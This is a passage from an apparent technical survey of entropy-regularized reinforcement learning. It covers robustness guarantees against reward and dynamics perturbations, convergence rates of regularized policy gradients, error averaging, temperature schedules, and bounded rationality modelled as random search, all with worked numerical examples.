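In the three-action example, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform default and τ = 0.5, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.3455 and raises the others by 0.1545 and 0.6545. Every action is then worth 0.6545, the optimal free energy. This makes the agent indifferent between the actions, just as each player at a Nash equilibrium is indifferent between the actions in their mixed strategy. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary could lower its reward by almost 0.549, leaving the agent with about 0.451.

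### Which reward changes are covered

The guarantee is that a policy earns at least its free energy under the changed reward U − δ whenever

Σ ρ(a) exp(δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The adversary's total is never below the free energy. When the condition holds, the charge is zero or negative, so the reward part alone is at least as large as the free energy. If the sum is A > 1, the guaranteed reward falls by τ log A, because subtracting τ log A from every δ brings the sum back to 1.

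Suppose the second and third actions in the example are each worth 1 more than the agent believed. The condition then allows the first action to be worth 0.50 less. Under these rewards the soft agent earns 0.79, while an agent that always takes the first action earns 0.50.

The soft agent can do worse in most cases despite its worst-case guarantee. Suppose the first reward is 0.3 lower than the agent assumed and the others are correct. The sum is then 1.27, so the condition fails, and the guaranteed reward drops to 0.533. The soft agent earns 0.588, which is more than the guarantee but less than the 0.7 earned by always taking the first action. With the other rewards unchanged, the soft agent earns more only if the assumed first reward is more than 0.63 too high.

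The condition also excludes many ordinary errors. Because the exponential function is convex, a sum of at most 1 implies that the average of δ under the default is at most zero, so no covered change lowers the default policy's expected reward. An error that only lowers rewards, such as a designer's failure to count the wear on a motor, is never covered, however small. In language-model training, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the sum is infinite and there is no guarantee at any temperature.

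With an entropy bonus instead of an information cost, the condition loses the factor ρ(a) and becomes Σ exp(δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1. Each term must then be at most 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards. In the example, the worst case makes every action worth 1.204, more than any action was worth originally. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) used this form in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* and reached the surprising conclusion that a higher temperature makes an agent robust to fewer reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues trace that conclusion to the missing default ρ. Leaving it out matters because the guarantee is about the value of the objective, which the constant τ log|A| changes.

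### Temperature and default

With the default included, a higher temperature enlarges the covered set. It also lowers the reward that the agent can count on. The largest reduction the condition allows for a single action is just under −τ log ρ(a), and reaching it requires enormous increases for all the others. For the three-action example, the figures are:

| Temperature τ | Limit on the reduction for one action | Guaranteed reward |
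|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6545 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.541 |

The uniform default policy, which needs no training, earns at least 0.5 under every covered change. At τ = 2, the agent is protected against large reward reductions, but its guarantee is barely above 0.5. As τ goes to zero, the set of covered changes shrinks until it contains only reward increases.

A non-uniform default protects some actions more than others. At τ = 0.5, an action with a default probability of 0.1 is protected against a loss of up to 1.15 in reward, but one with a default probability of 0.9 is protected against a loss of only 0.05. A learned default raises the guaranteed reward because the agent subtracts less information cost, but it gives almost no protection if the agent's habitual action turns out worse than expected.

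### Sequences of decisions

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved the corresponding duality for Markov decision processes. The adversary now picks a changed reward r′(s, a) for every state and action. The best regularized value equals the minimum, over all choices of r′, of the best unregularized value under r′ plus a penalty for the change. For soft actor-critic with a uniform default, the penalty is τ · max_s (A(s) − 1), where A(s) is the average of exp((r(s, a) − r′(s, a))/τ) over actions. Because the penalty depends only on the state with the largest A(s), the adversary can change rewards in every other state until A(s) is equally large there, without increasing the penalty.

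The one-shot guarantee extends to sequential problems with discounted rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues require the condition on exp(δ/τ) to hold in each state separately. Changing the reward doesn't change which states a fixed policy visits, so the one-shot inequality applies at every visit. The discounted total under the changed reward is therefore at least the discounted free energy.

For the best policy, the worst change subtracts Q(s, a) − F(s) from the reward, where both values include future information costs. For the machine that its operator can run hard or gently, at τ = 0.1, the adversary cuts the reward for gentle running from 0.8 to 0.753 and raises the reward for hard running from 1 to 1.092. A working machine is then worth 7.53 whichever way the operator runs it. The adversary can't reduce the reward for repairing a broken machine, because repair is the only action in that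 state, so no other reward can rise to offset a cut.

Brekelmans and colleagues computed such changes for an agent in a grid world that received a reward of 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping into water. When the agent was next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. At a low temperature, the adversary was so weak that the agent behaved almost deterministically.

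Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal, without regularization, for the worst-case reward. They value this result because it makes the policy rational for some reward in the sense of standard utility theory. With relative entropy, the result is weaker than it sounds because the adversary makes all actions equally good. Every policy is then optimal for that reward, including one that always runs the machine hard.

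### Starting from the expected errors

A designer who knows which errors to expect can work in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against the worst of them. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) do this in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. The penalty is the largest value of Σ π(a) δ(a) over the set. If the errors in a state can be any numbers whose squares sum to at most c², the penalty is c times the square root of Σ π(a)². An agent that always takes one action has a penalty of c, and one that chooses uniformly among three has a penalty of 0.58c. This penalty also favours random policies, but it differs from entropy, and it does cover errors that only lower rewards.

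This approach gives exactly the information cost only if the set depends on the policy. The reward for each action can then fall by at most τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)), the amount in the worst case above. For the Boltzmann policy in the three-action example, the first reward can fall by up to 0.3455, but the second must rise by at least 0.1545 and the third by at least 0.6545, so the set excludes the original rewards. The set in Brekelmans and colleagues' condition contains both this set and the original rewards, and it is the same for every policy.

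Derman and colleagues also show that a penalty on the policy alone accounts only for uncertain rewards, while uncertain dynamics require a penalty that also depends on the values of states. In the machine example, if hard running breaks the machine 60% of the time instead of 50%, and the operator runs it gently afterwards, one hard run loses 0.1 × 0.9 × (8 − 7.2) = 0.072. If a broken machine had a value of zero, the same change would lose 0.72. This difference can't be determined from the randomness of the operator's policy.

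### A theorem for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine nevertheless derive a guarantee for changed dynamics from the entropy bonus. They avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a different reward in training from the one it should earn later. The setting is a task of T steps with positive rewards, no discounting and τ = 1. The training reward is

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

where H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state under the original dynamics p. The logarithm makes the agent averse to low rewards. The entropy term draws it towards transitions that are already random, where an adversary has less to exploit.

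They measure the difference between p and the changed dynamics p̃ by adding up, over the steps of an episode,

log Σ p(s′|s, a)/p̃(s′|s, a), summed over all actions and next states

The covered set contains all dynamics for which this total, averaged over episodes under the original dynamics, is at most a budget ε. Let J be the agent's total of r̄ plus policy entropy under the original dynamics. For every p̃ in the set, the expected total of the original reward r is then at least

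T exp(J − ε)

The proof starts from the logarithm of the expected reward under p̃. Weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under p̃ to its probability under p rewrites this expectation as an average over episodes under the original dynamics. Applying Jensen's inequality twice moves the logarithm inside the averages and gives a lower bound, which is log T plus the expected sum over steps of (1/T) log r minus log(p/p̃). The change in dynamics now appears as an amount subtracted from a reward, so the duality from the reward game applies. By that duality, the average of log(p/p̃) is at most the difference measure minus the joint entropy of the action and the next state, and this joint entropy supplies the two entropy terms in J.

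The published inequality omits the −ε, and without it the result is false. For example, in a one-step problem with a reward of 1, two actions that the agent chooses equally often, and two next states that are equally likely whatever it does, J = log 4. The published formula then guarantees a total of at least 4, but the agent can only earn 1, or 1.69 with its entropy bonus. The paper's budget ε is also log 4 in this case, so subtracting it from J lowers the guarantee to the correct value of 1. The proof introduces the error when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty and drops the limit's constant term.

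The guarantee can be very weak even when it is correct. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the agent earns 1 at each of 20 steps. It has two actions and takes one of them 90% of the time. The agent earns 20 in total, but with a budget just large enough to include the unchanged dynamics, the guaranteed total is 0.013. The guarantee shrinks exponentially with the total information cost because the formula averages the logarithm of the reward over the episode but adds up the entropy terms.

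The theorem also differs from normal practice in using an altered reward. Eysenbach and Levine point out that every use of maximum-entropy training solves a robust problem for some other reward. That reward may have little to do with the task. In a 100-step episode with equally noisy transitions, for example, training rewards of 1 and 0.9 for two actions correspond to rewards in the robust problem that differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

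### Do the covered dynamics resemble real disturbances?

The measure of difference is infinite if the new dynamics rule out a transition that used to be possible. A new wall can do this, and so can a change to a robot's mass in a deterministic simulator, because the robot no longer moves to the same next position. Eysenbach and Levine give an example in which the state moves with normally distributed noise, and note that an adversary who shifts the average movement must also increase the variance to keep the measure finite. A steady wind that pushes a drone sideways without making its motion noisier would not be covered.

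Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of perturbations differs from those normally used in robust control, and that maximum-entropy agents may not be robust to the usual sets. They also say that the altered reward is hard to estimate unless the transitions are equally noisy everywhere. Their experiments, which add obstacles and change masses, therefore test a broader claim than the theorem supports.

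### Experiments with disturbances

In one of these experiments, Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, once with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and once with 0.00001, using the same code. They then placed three 3 cm wide blocks across the direct path. The agent trained with the larger coefficient had learned many routes and often got around the blocks, while the other almost always hit them. In a second test on this task, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Every agent did well without this disturbance, whatever its coefficient, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with large displacements.

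In a harder test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst position for the hole. Both the soft and the ordinary agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the hole moved only slightly. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, only the soft agent succeeded, and at larger shifts both failed. These results favour the entropy term, and the tests with several coefficients suggest that it caused the improvement. But the benefit requires a fairly large coefficient, which also makes the bias against precise actions largest.

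Eysenbach and Levine also tested robustness to changed rewards on four standard control tasks. They scored each agent on the worst-case reward, r − log π(a|s), and only soft actor-critic did well. This is weak evidence because the average of that reward is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what soft actor-critic maximizes in training, apart from the temperature.

Suppose four routes lead to a goal and an obstacle blocks one of them. An agent that picks a route at random succeeds 75% of the time wherever the obstacle is. An agent that always takes the same route fails if the obstacle is on that route and succeeds otherwise. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on any route, both agents succeed 75% of the time on average. Randomness therefore helps against an opponent who knows the agent's habits. It also helps when an obstacle is most likely to appear on the obvious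 route, as in the blocks experiment. An agent that could see the obstacle and plan around it would do better than either.

Randomness at each step doesn't guarantee varied routes or wide exploration, so *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the entropy of the states an agent visits.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy is a poor substitute for the entropy term. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past them and became more random later, where mistakes did little harm. It often avoided a new L-shaped obstacle. The ordinary policy always hit the obstacle, and adding enough noise to get around it also sent the agent into the penalized regions.

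The guarantees apply to the stochastic policy. Developers who deploy only the mean action of a trained Gaussian policy lose them, even if training with entropy has improved the policy in other ways.

### Comparison with purpose-built robust training

Robust reinforcement learning usually trains an agent for the worst case in a set the designer specifies. Derman and colleagues explain that this can be intractable unless the possible errors in different states are independent, and that even then each update requires solving an extra optimization problem. Their method uses penalties on both policies and values to avoid most of that extra computation.

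Eysenbach and Levine compared soft actor-critic with two methods from 2019, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train the agent against a second player that disturbs its actions. They tested the trained robots with altered masses, using five training runs and 30 episodes for each. With a large entropy coefficient, soft actor-critic did at least about as well as the purpose-built methods and is much simpler to use.

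The older methods build on DDPG, a weaker algorithm than soft actor-critic. To check whether this explained the result, Eysenbach and Levine gave them larger networks, twin critics or more exploration noise. Most of these changes made little difference, but with larger networks PR-MDP became the best method on the one-legged hopper when the added mass was large.

When the designer can list the possible rewards, optimizing directly for the worst case has an advantage over maximizing entropy. Eysenbach and Levine created ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. For each problem, they searched for a training reward whose covered set included all five functions, and used the Boltzmann policy for that reward. On average, this policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy that judged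 each action by its lowest possible reward. Fictitious play, which repeatedly plays the agent against an adversary, converges to 100%. The entropy-based policy lost the remaining 9% because it also guarded against many reward functions that the designer had no reason to expect.

Comparisons between different algorithms leave it unclear how much of any difference is due to entropy. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses only PPO and varies the temperature, with ten independently trained agents at each of five settings. The agents train without observation noise and are then tested with it. None of the theorems above directly covers this disturbance, because it changes what the agent observes but not the reward or the dynamics. If entropy helps against it, there must be another explanation, such as a network whose output changes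 less sharply with its input.

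## Does the entropy term make learning easier to optimize?

An entropy term might make a good policy easier to find even if it didn't improve exploration or robustness. It could give the problem a single best policy and a smoother objective, reduce the number of training steps, or make training less sensitive to errors in the estimated values. In each case, it matters whether training gets closer to the policy with the most reward, not counting the entropy term, or only to the optimum of the entropy-regularized objective.

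### A single best policy

If two actions tie for best on reward alone, every mixture of them is also optimal. Adding an entropy bonus or an information cost leaves only one optimal policy, because the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

The problem also has no local maxima below the global one when a policy is described by how often it visits each state–action pair. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, and so is the constraint that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it. Subtracting a convex penalty from the expected reward gives a concave function, which cannot have such maxima. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (Neu, Jonsson and Gómez, 2017) uses this formulation for tasks judged by long-run average reward. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the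 corresponding formulation for discounted tasks.

Learning algorithms usually adjust a network's weights rather than visit frequencies. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the objective isn't concave in the weights, even with a single state and an entropy bonus. So even when there is only one best policy, gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find it quickly.

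### How fast policy gradients converge

Mei and colleagues studied a policy with one adjustable logit for each state–action pair. With a single state, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit of action a is

π(a) [r(a) − average reward]

The factor π(a) makes learning slow. An action the agent rarely takes gets only small updates, even if it is the best one, and all gradients approach zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the lost reward falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and that no step size up to 1 gives a faster rate. With an entropy bonus, the distance from the regularized optimum shrinks exponentially.

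The difference comes from the gradient near the optimum. A small step raises the objective by about the step size times the squared gradient. Let δ be the remaining shortfall from the optimum. Without entropy, the optimum lies at infinite logits and the gradient is roughly proportional to δ, so each step reduces δ by an amount proportional to δ², which gives the 1/t rate. With entropy, the objective has a rounded peak at finite logits and the gradient is at least proportional to √δ, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of δ.

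That fixed fraction can be tiny. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0. Let x be the difference between their logits, p the probability of the worse action and η the step size. Each update raises x by

2η p(1 − p)(1 − τx)

Without entropy, the last factor is 1. An agent that starts with equal probabilities has x = 0, and x then rises, so the entropy term slows every later step. With η = 0.4, plain policy gradient cuts the lost reward to 1% in about 134 steps and to 0.1% in about 1,260. With τ = 0.5, the agent approaches its optimum quickly, but that optimum loses 12% of the reward. With τ = 0.1, the optimum loses only 0.005%, but near the optimum, the agent's remaining distance from it shrinks by a factor of e only once every 275,000 steps. Plain policy gradient reaches a 0.005% loss after about 27,600 steps.

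The entropy term speeds up learning after a bad start. If the agent initially takes the better action 0.1% of the time, x is −6.9, and at τ = 0.5 the last factor is about 4.5. The agent then needs about 330 steps to reach equal probabilities, compared with 1,270 without the entropy term.

Without an entropy term, a bad starting policy can make learning much slower. Mei and colleagues give an example of this with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions was close to optimal after 100 steps. A policy that started with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 first moved towards the second action and took more than 7,000 steps to recover.

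Mei and colleagues therefore suggest using the entropy bonus until the best action is also the most likely, and then removing it. They prove that the first phase takes at most on the order of exp(1/τ) steps, where τ is the temperature. They also consider lowering the temperature in proportion to 1/log t, but they have only encouraging simulations and a partial proof for this schedule.

### Natural policy gradient and soft policy iteration

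The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much the policy changes rather than how much the logits change, which removes the troublesome factor π(a). Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, show that with an entropy bonus the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)^(1−w) exp(w Q(s, a)/τ), where w = ητ/(1 − γ)

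Here Q is the soft action value of the old policy, and w lies between 0 and 1. The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the old policy and the Boltzmann policy. If w = 1, the old policy drops out of the average, and the update is exactly soft policy iteration.

With exact values, each step multiplies the bound on the error in Q by 1 − w(1 − γ). For soft policy iteration, this factor is γ at every temperature. Ordinary policy iteration has the same guarantee, so entropy isn't the reason soft policy iteration is fast. Cen and colleagues prove that soft policy iteration speeds up near the regularized optimum, where each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

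### Temperature, bias and number of steps

All these fast rates are for convergence to the regularized optimum. Getting close to the maximum plain reward requires a low temperature τ, but with a fixed step size η, lowering τ also lowers w. The table shows the effect for two actions with γ = 0.9. The last two columns give the steps needed to cut the guaranteed error by a factor of 100.

| Temperature τ | Bound on regularization bias | Steps with η = 1 | Steps with w = 1 |
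|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 459 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 4,603 | 44 |

To guarantee a plain loss of at most ε, Cen and colleagues set τ = (1 − γ)ε/(4 log|A|). With a fixed step size, the number of steps grows as (1/ε) log(1/ε). Natural policy gradient without entropy is guaranteed to reach the same loss in on the order of 1/ε steps, so entropy no longer gives an exponential advantage, although its constants can still be better when η is large. With w = 1, the number of steps grows only as log(1/ε), but the method turns into ordinary policy iteration as τ falls.

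A problem with a single state shows why the guarantee without entropy looks so slow. After t natural-gradient steps of size η from a uniform start, the agent follows the Boltzmann policy at temperature 1/(ηt). If there are only two actions and their rewards differ by Δ, the loss is Δ/(1 + exp(ηΔt)), which falls exponentially with t. However, at any t, some value of Δ makes the loss as large as 0.28/(ηt), so a guarantee that covers every Δ can't shrink faster than 1/t.

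Cen and colleagues also cite a proof that natural policy gradient without entropy converges exponentially if it searches for the best step size at each update. The proof's bound on the number of steps is larger than theirs by a factor of at least the number of states.

### The shape of the objective

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) measured how randomness changes the objective that gradient ascent maximizes. From a given set of policy parameters, they took a small step in a random direction and an equal step in the opposite direction, and recorded how each step changed the return. The difference between the two changes measures the slope in that direction, and their sum measures the curvature. If both steps lower the return in every direction, the starting point is probably a local maximum. They also evaluated the return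 along the straight line between two trained policies.

Their first task was a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated the gradients exactly, which ruled out sampling noise and failure to discover the larger reward as causes of poor results. About 25% of random starting points still led to the small reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus that decayed during training. Without the bonus, the poor solution lay on a plateau, separated from the good one by a valley. Adding the bonus made many directions lead upwards from the poor solution.

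Ahmed and colleagues trained Gaussian policies for three simulated robots, fixing the standard deviation σ to control randomness directly, and tested the trained policies without noise. On Hopper and Walker, policies with σ above 0.1 learned faster and ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, and the curvature on Hopper fluctuated less during training. At one poor Hopper solution, the objective for a deterministic policy curved downwards in about 84% of directions. At σ = 1, nearly all the curvature was too small to distinguish from sampling noise, and the return rose steadily along the line to a better solution.

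On HalfCheetah, more randomness sped up early learning somewhat, but every value of σ led to a similar final reward. The curvature hardly changed, and Ahmed and colleagues found no comparable upward paths. HalfCheetah's mechanics closely resemble those of the other two robots, so it is hard to predict where entropy will help.

Randomness in the policy smooths the objective. Suppose only actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward and a Gaussian policy is centred on 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of a reward is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the gradient is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 4.8%, and the gradient points towards the target. Once the centre reaches 0, however, the narrow policy succeeds 68% of the time and the wide one only 8%, so the randomness that helped the agent find the target then has to be removed.

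These measurements come from policies with only hundreds of parameters and five training runs per setting. In a large network, random directions could easily miss the few that matter.

### Averaging out errors

If every estimate of Q is off by at most δ, Cen and colleagues guarantee only that soft policy iteration eventually gets within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of the best soft Q, or 180δ when γ = 0.9. They note that ordinary policy iteration tolerates errors of the same size, so entropy gives no extra protection in the worst case.

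The worst case assumes that errors push in the same direction in every round. When errors vary, a penalty for leaving the previous policy can average them out, as Vieillard and colleagues argued in "Leverage the Average" in 2020. When the previous policy is the default, as described earlier, each round multiplies the probability of action a by a factor proportional to exp(Qₖ(a)/τ₂), where Qₖ is the current estimate and τ₂ is the price of one nat. After k rounds from a uniform start, the policy is

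πₖ(a) ∝ exp((Q₀(a) + … + Qₖ₋₁(a))/τ₂) = exp(k Q̄(a)/τ₂)

where Q̄ is the average of the k estimates. The agent therefore follows the Boltzmann policy for the averaged values, at a temperature of τ₂/k. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 estimates has an error of only 0.1. For two actions whose true values differ by 0.5, the latest estimates alone rank them wrongly 36% of the time, while averages of 100 estimates do so 0.02% of the time.

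With a single state, n actions and fixed true values, the bias bound then limits the lost reward to

τ₂ log n/k + 2 × (largest average error)

The first term vanishes as k grows, and the second shrinks when errors are random, because they tend to cancel in the average. Systematic errors, such as the overestimation from taking a maximum, remain. In a task with many steps, the true values also change as the policy improves, so the average includes outdated values. *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) instead uses a weighted average, which can give less weight to less reliable rounds.

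An entropy bonus with price τ₁ flattens this default, as it does in Distral, and the update becomes

πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a)^β exp(Qₖ(a)/(τ₁ + τ₂)), where β = τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂)

An estimate that is j rounds old has βʲ times the weight of the latest one, so the agent gradually forgets old estimates. This is the natural-gradient update with w = 1 − β, so a small step size acts as a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. When τ₁ and τ₂ are equal, the averaged error settles at 58% of the error in a single estimate. When τ₂ is nine times τ₁, it settles at 23%. With the entropy bonus alone, β is 0 and the agent uses only the latest estimate, so no errors average out.

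Forgetting helps when early estimates are badly outdated, but it prevents random errors from fully averaging out. Kitamura and colleagues note that the entropy bonus also introduces a lasting bias, whereas the penalty for moving away from the previous policy vanishes at convergence.

### Other convex penalties

Most of these guarantees don't depend on the logarithm in the entropy term. Suppose the agent pays Ω(π) in each state, where Ω is any strongly convex function, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. The value of a state is then

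F(s) = max over π of [Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − Ω(π)]

The bracket is strictly concave, so only one policy maximizes it. Because probabilities sum to 1, raising every Q by c raises F by exactly c. Raising any single Q never lowers F. These two properties guarantee that each sweep of value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, as in the soft case. If the largest and smallest values of Ω differ by D, the regularization bias is at most D/(1 − γ).

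Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin developed this general theory in 2019. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) applies it to agents that can't observe the full state. Cen and colleagues credit both Geist's group and Neu, Jonsson and Gómez with connecting regularized decision processes to mirror descent, a standard convex optimization method that penalizes distance from the previous solution.

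For example, if Ω is half the sum of the squared probabilities and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the best policy has probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This penalty gives a unique optimum and the same rate of convergence, but it can give bad actions zero probability, and it doesn't measure information. Penalizing the squared distance from the previous policy also adds up successive estimates, except where a probability would otherwise become negative.

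The argument for relative entropy as a cost of deliberation relied on additivity, which these optimization guarantees don't require. An engineer can therefore add an entropy term to stabilize training without assuming that the agent's resources are limited.

### Data, function approximation and cooling

A regularized problem can require less data. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that knows the rewards and can ask a simulator for a random next state from any state–action pair. With K such pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ), getting within ε of the regularized optimum takes about

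K H³/(ε max(ε, τ))

samples, up to constants and logarithms, and for small enough ε no method can do better. If γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, this is 10,000 per pair, compared with 100,000 without regularization.

The saving arises because a Boltzmann policy responds gradually to errors. When the errors in Q are small compared with τ, the free energy lost in a state is about the variance of the errors across actions divided by 2τ, so halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can lose reward in proportion to the error. Liu found both regimes in simulations on a small problem, and the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted pattern.

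The saving disappears if the goal is to maximize reward alone, because the temperature must then be about ε/(H log|A|). This is usually below ε, so the formula returns to K H³/ε². Liu proves that the default policy is within H³/(8τ) of the regularized optimum before the learner has seen any data. This bound shrinks as the temperature τ rises, so a high temperature makes learning easier partly because the learner starts closer to that optimum.

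Liu's simulator removes the need to explore. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) study agents that gather their own data, and show that the agents' total loss grows only with the logarithm of time. They too measure the loss against the regularized objective.

Large problems also need function approximation, in which the agent estimates values from features of each state instead of storing them in a table. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that, under some extra conditions, the error still shrinks exponentially, down to a floor set by how well the features can represent the values. The entropy term helps by keeping every action's probability away from zero.

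*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that, with linear features, the strength of the KL penalty (the temperature τ) plays a similar role to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A large gap keeps small value errors from changing which action looks best, and a high temperature limits how much those errors change the policy, because an error of δ in the values changes any action's log-probability by at most 2δ/τ.

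The schedule for lowering the temperature matters because smoothing helps early in training, while bias does more harm later. In *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026) derive a schedule from the physics of slowly driven systems. The temperature τ falls at a rate proportional to τ²/√C, where C measures how strongly rewards fluctuate and how long the fluctuations persist, so cooling slows when rewards are erratic. If C stays constant, 1/τ grows in proportion to training time, which is the schedule Fox and colleagues used for G-learning.

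On the simulated Humanoid robot, this schedule outperformed soft actor-critic's automatic tuning and varied less between runs. The automatic method first lowered the temperature so quickly that the policy became nearly deterministic, and then had to raise it again. Adamczyk and colleagues' derivation of the schedule assumes that the temperature changes slowly enough for the policy to stay close to its optimum at each temperature, which may not hold while a neural network is training.

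## Does a uniform default measure limited resources?

An entropy term can make training easier even for an agent with unlimited resources. In the theory of bounded rationality, however, the term must measure a resource the agent uses to make each decision. With a uniform default, the information cost measures how far the agent's choices are from choosing uniformly at random among the available actions. Whether the agent needs more time, energy or computation as that distance grows depends on how it makes decisions.

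### Deliberation as search

The theory fits best when the agent decides by random search, a procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe. The agent has too many options to examine them all, so it draws one from its default and checks its utility. It accepts option a with probability

exp((U(a) − U*)/τ)

where U* is an aspiration level, usually the highest utility that any option could have. After a rejection, the agent draws again. It can also examine many options in parallel and take any that it accepts. On each draw, the chance of drawing and accepting option a is proportional to ρ(a) exp(U(a)/τ), so the final choice follows the Boltzmann policy.

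The chance that a single draw succeeds is

p = Σ ρ(a) exp((U(a) − U*)/τ) = Z exp(−U*/τ)

and the expected number of draws is N = 1/p. Taking logarithms and using F = τ log Z gives

log N = (U* − F)/τ

The free energy F is expected utility minus τ KL(π‖ρ). With β = 1/τ, the result is therefore

log N = KL(π‖ρ) + β (U* − Σ π(a) U(a))

The logarithm of the expected number of draws equals the relative entropy plus β times the shortfall from the best utility.

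In the three-action example, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform default and τ = 0.5, the agent accepts the three actions with probabilities 1, 0.368 and 0.135. It accepts about half of its draws, so it needs N = 2.0 draws on average. The relative entropy is 0.266 nats and β times the shortfall is 0.425. They sum to 0.691, which is log N. Using relative entropy alone would give only 1.3 draws. The number of draws matches the free energy better than the information cost because F = U* − τ log N.

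The search takes no longer when the agent has more options, as long as good options make up the same share of the total. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of draws grew roughly in proportion to β. At τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89. To be sure of getting the maximum utility of 1, the agent would have to examine all million options.

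The agent needs to know roughly how good the best option could be. If it sets U* to 1.5 in the three-action example, it still follows the Boltzmann policy but needs 5.4 draws instead of 2.0. If it sets U* to 0.5, it accepts the first two actions whenever it draws them, so it can no longer favour the better one.

### The best use of a limited number of draws

An agent can reach the Boltzmann policy by searching, but another policy may make better use of the same number of draws. An agent that chooses among the options it has drawn can't choose an option more often than it draws it. Whatever its rule for stopping, therefore,

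π(a) ≤ N ρ(a)

An agent that makes two draws on average from a uniform default over three actions cannot choose any action with probability above ⅔. Its best policy chooses the first action ⅔ of the time and the second ⅓ of the time, for an expected utility of 0.833. The agent can follow this policy by always rejecting the third action and, in one decision out of three, deciding before it draws to reject the second as well. The Boltzmann policy has an expected utility of only 0.788 with practically the same number of draws.

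The difference is similar with a million options. An agent that accepts any option in the top 5.3% needs about 19 draws, as the Boltzmann agent does, but gets an average utility of 0.95 instead of 0.89. This rule is close to what Herbert Simon called satisficing, or taking the first option that meets a fixed standard. The Boltzmann agent does worse because it sometimes accepts a poor option and sometimes rejects a good one.

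In the three-action example, however, the fixed-standard policy has a relative entropy of 0.462 nats, while the Boltzmann policy has 0.266. The fixed-standard policy yields more utility per draw but less per nat, so if draws are the scarce resource, the Boltzmann policy isn't optimal. A defender of the theory could reply that the satisficing agent must know where the top 5.3% begins, while the Boltzmann agent only needs to know the highest utility. Even so, the search model supports the general idea that more deliberation makes choices less random, though it supports the exact formula less strongly.

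### Copies of an action

A uniform default depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the worst action in the example is to do nothing, and a new controller has seven extra buttons that also do nothing. The agent can achieve exactly what it could before, but a uniform default now gives each of the ten buttons a probability of 0.1. As a result, the probability of the best action falls from 0.665 to 0.408, and the expected number of draws rises from 2.0 to 4.1.

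If the eight useless buttons instead share the worst action's earlier default probability of ⅓, the best action keeps its probability of 0.665, and the agent still needs 2.0 draws. Ortega and colleagues show that, in general, dividing an option into finer ones doesn't change the search effort as long as the finer options share the original default probability and together have the same free energy.

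The uniform default would still be right for an agent that pressed buttons at random, because the extra buttons would lengthen its search. Using the default therefore assumes that the agent searches this way, and that assumption needs to be checked. In reinforcement learning, the list of actions usually comes from the simulator or the robot's control interface, so it is little evidence of how the agent searches.

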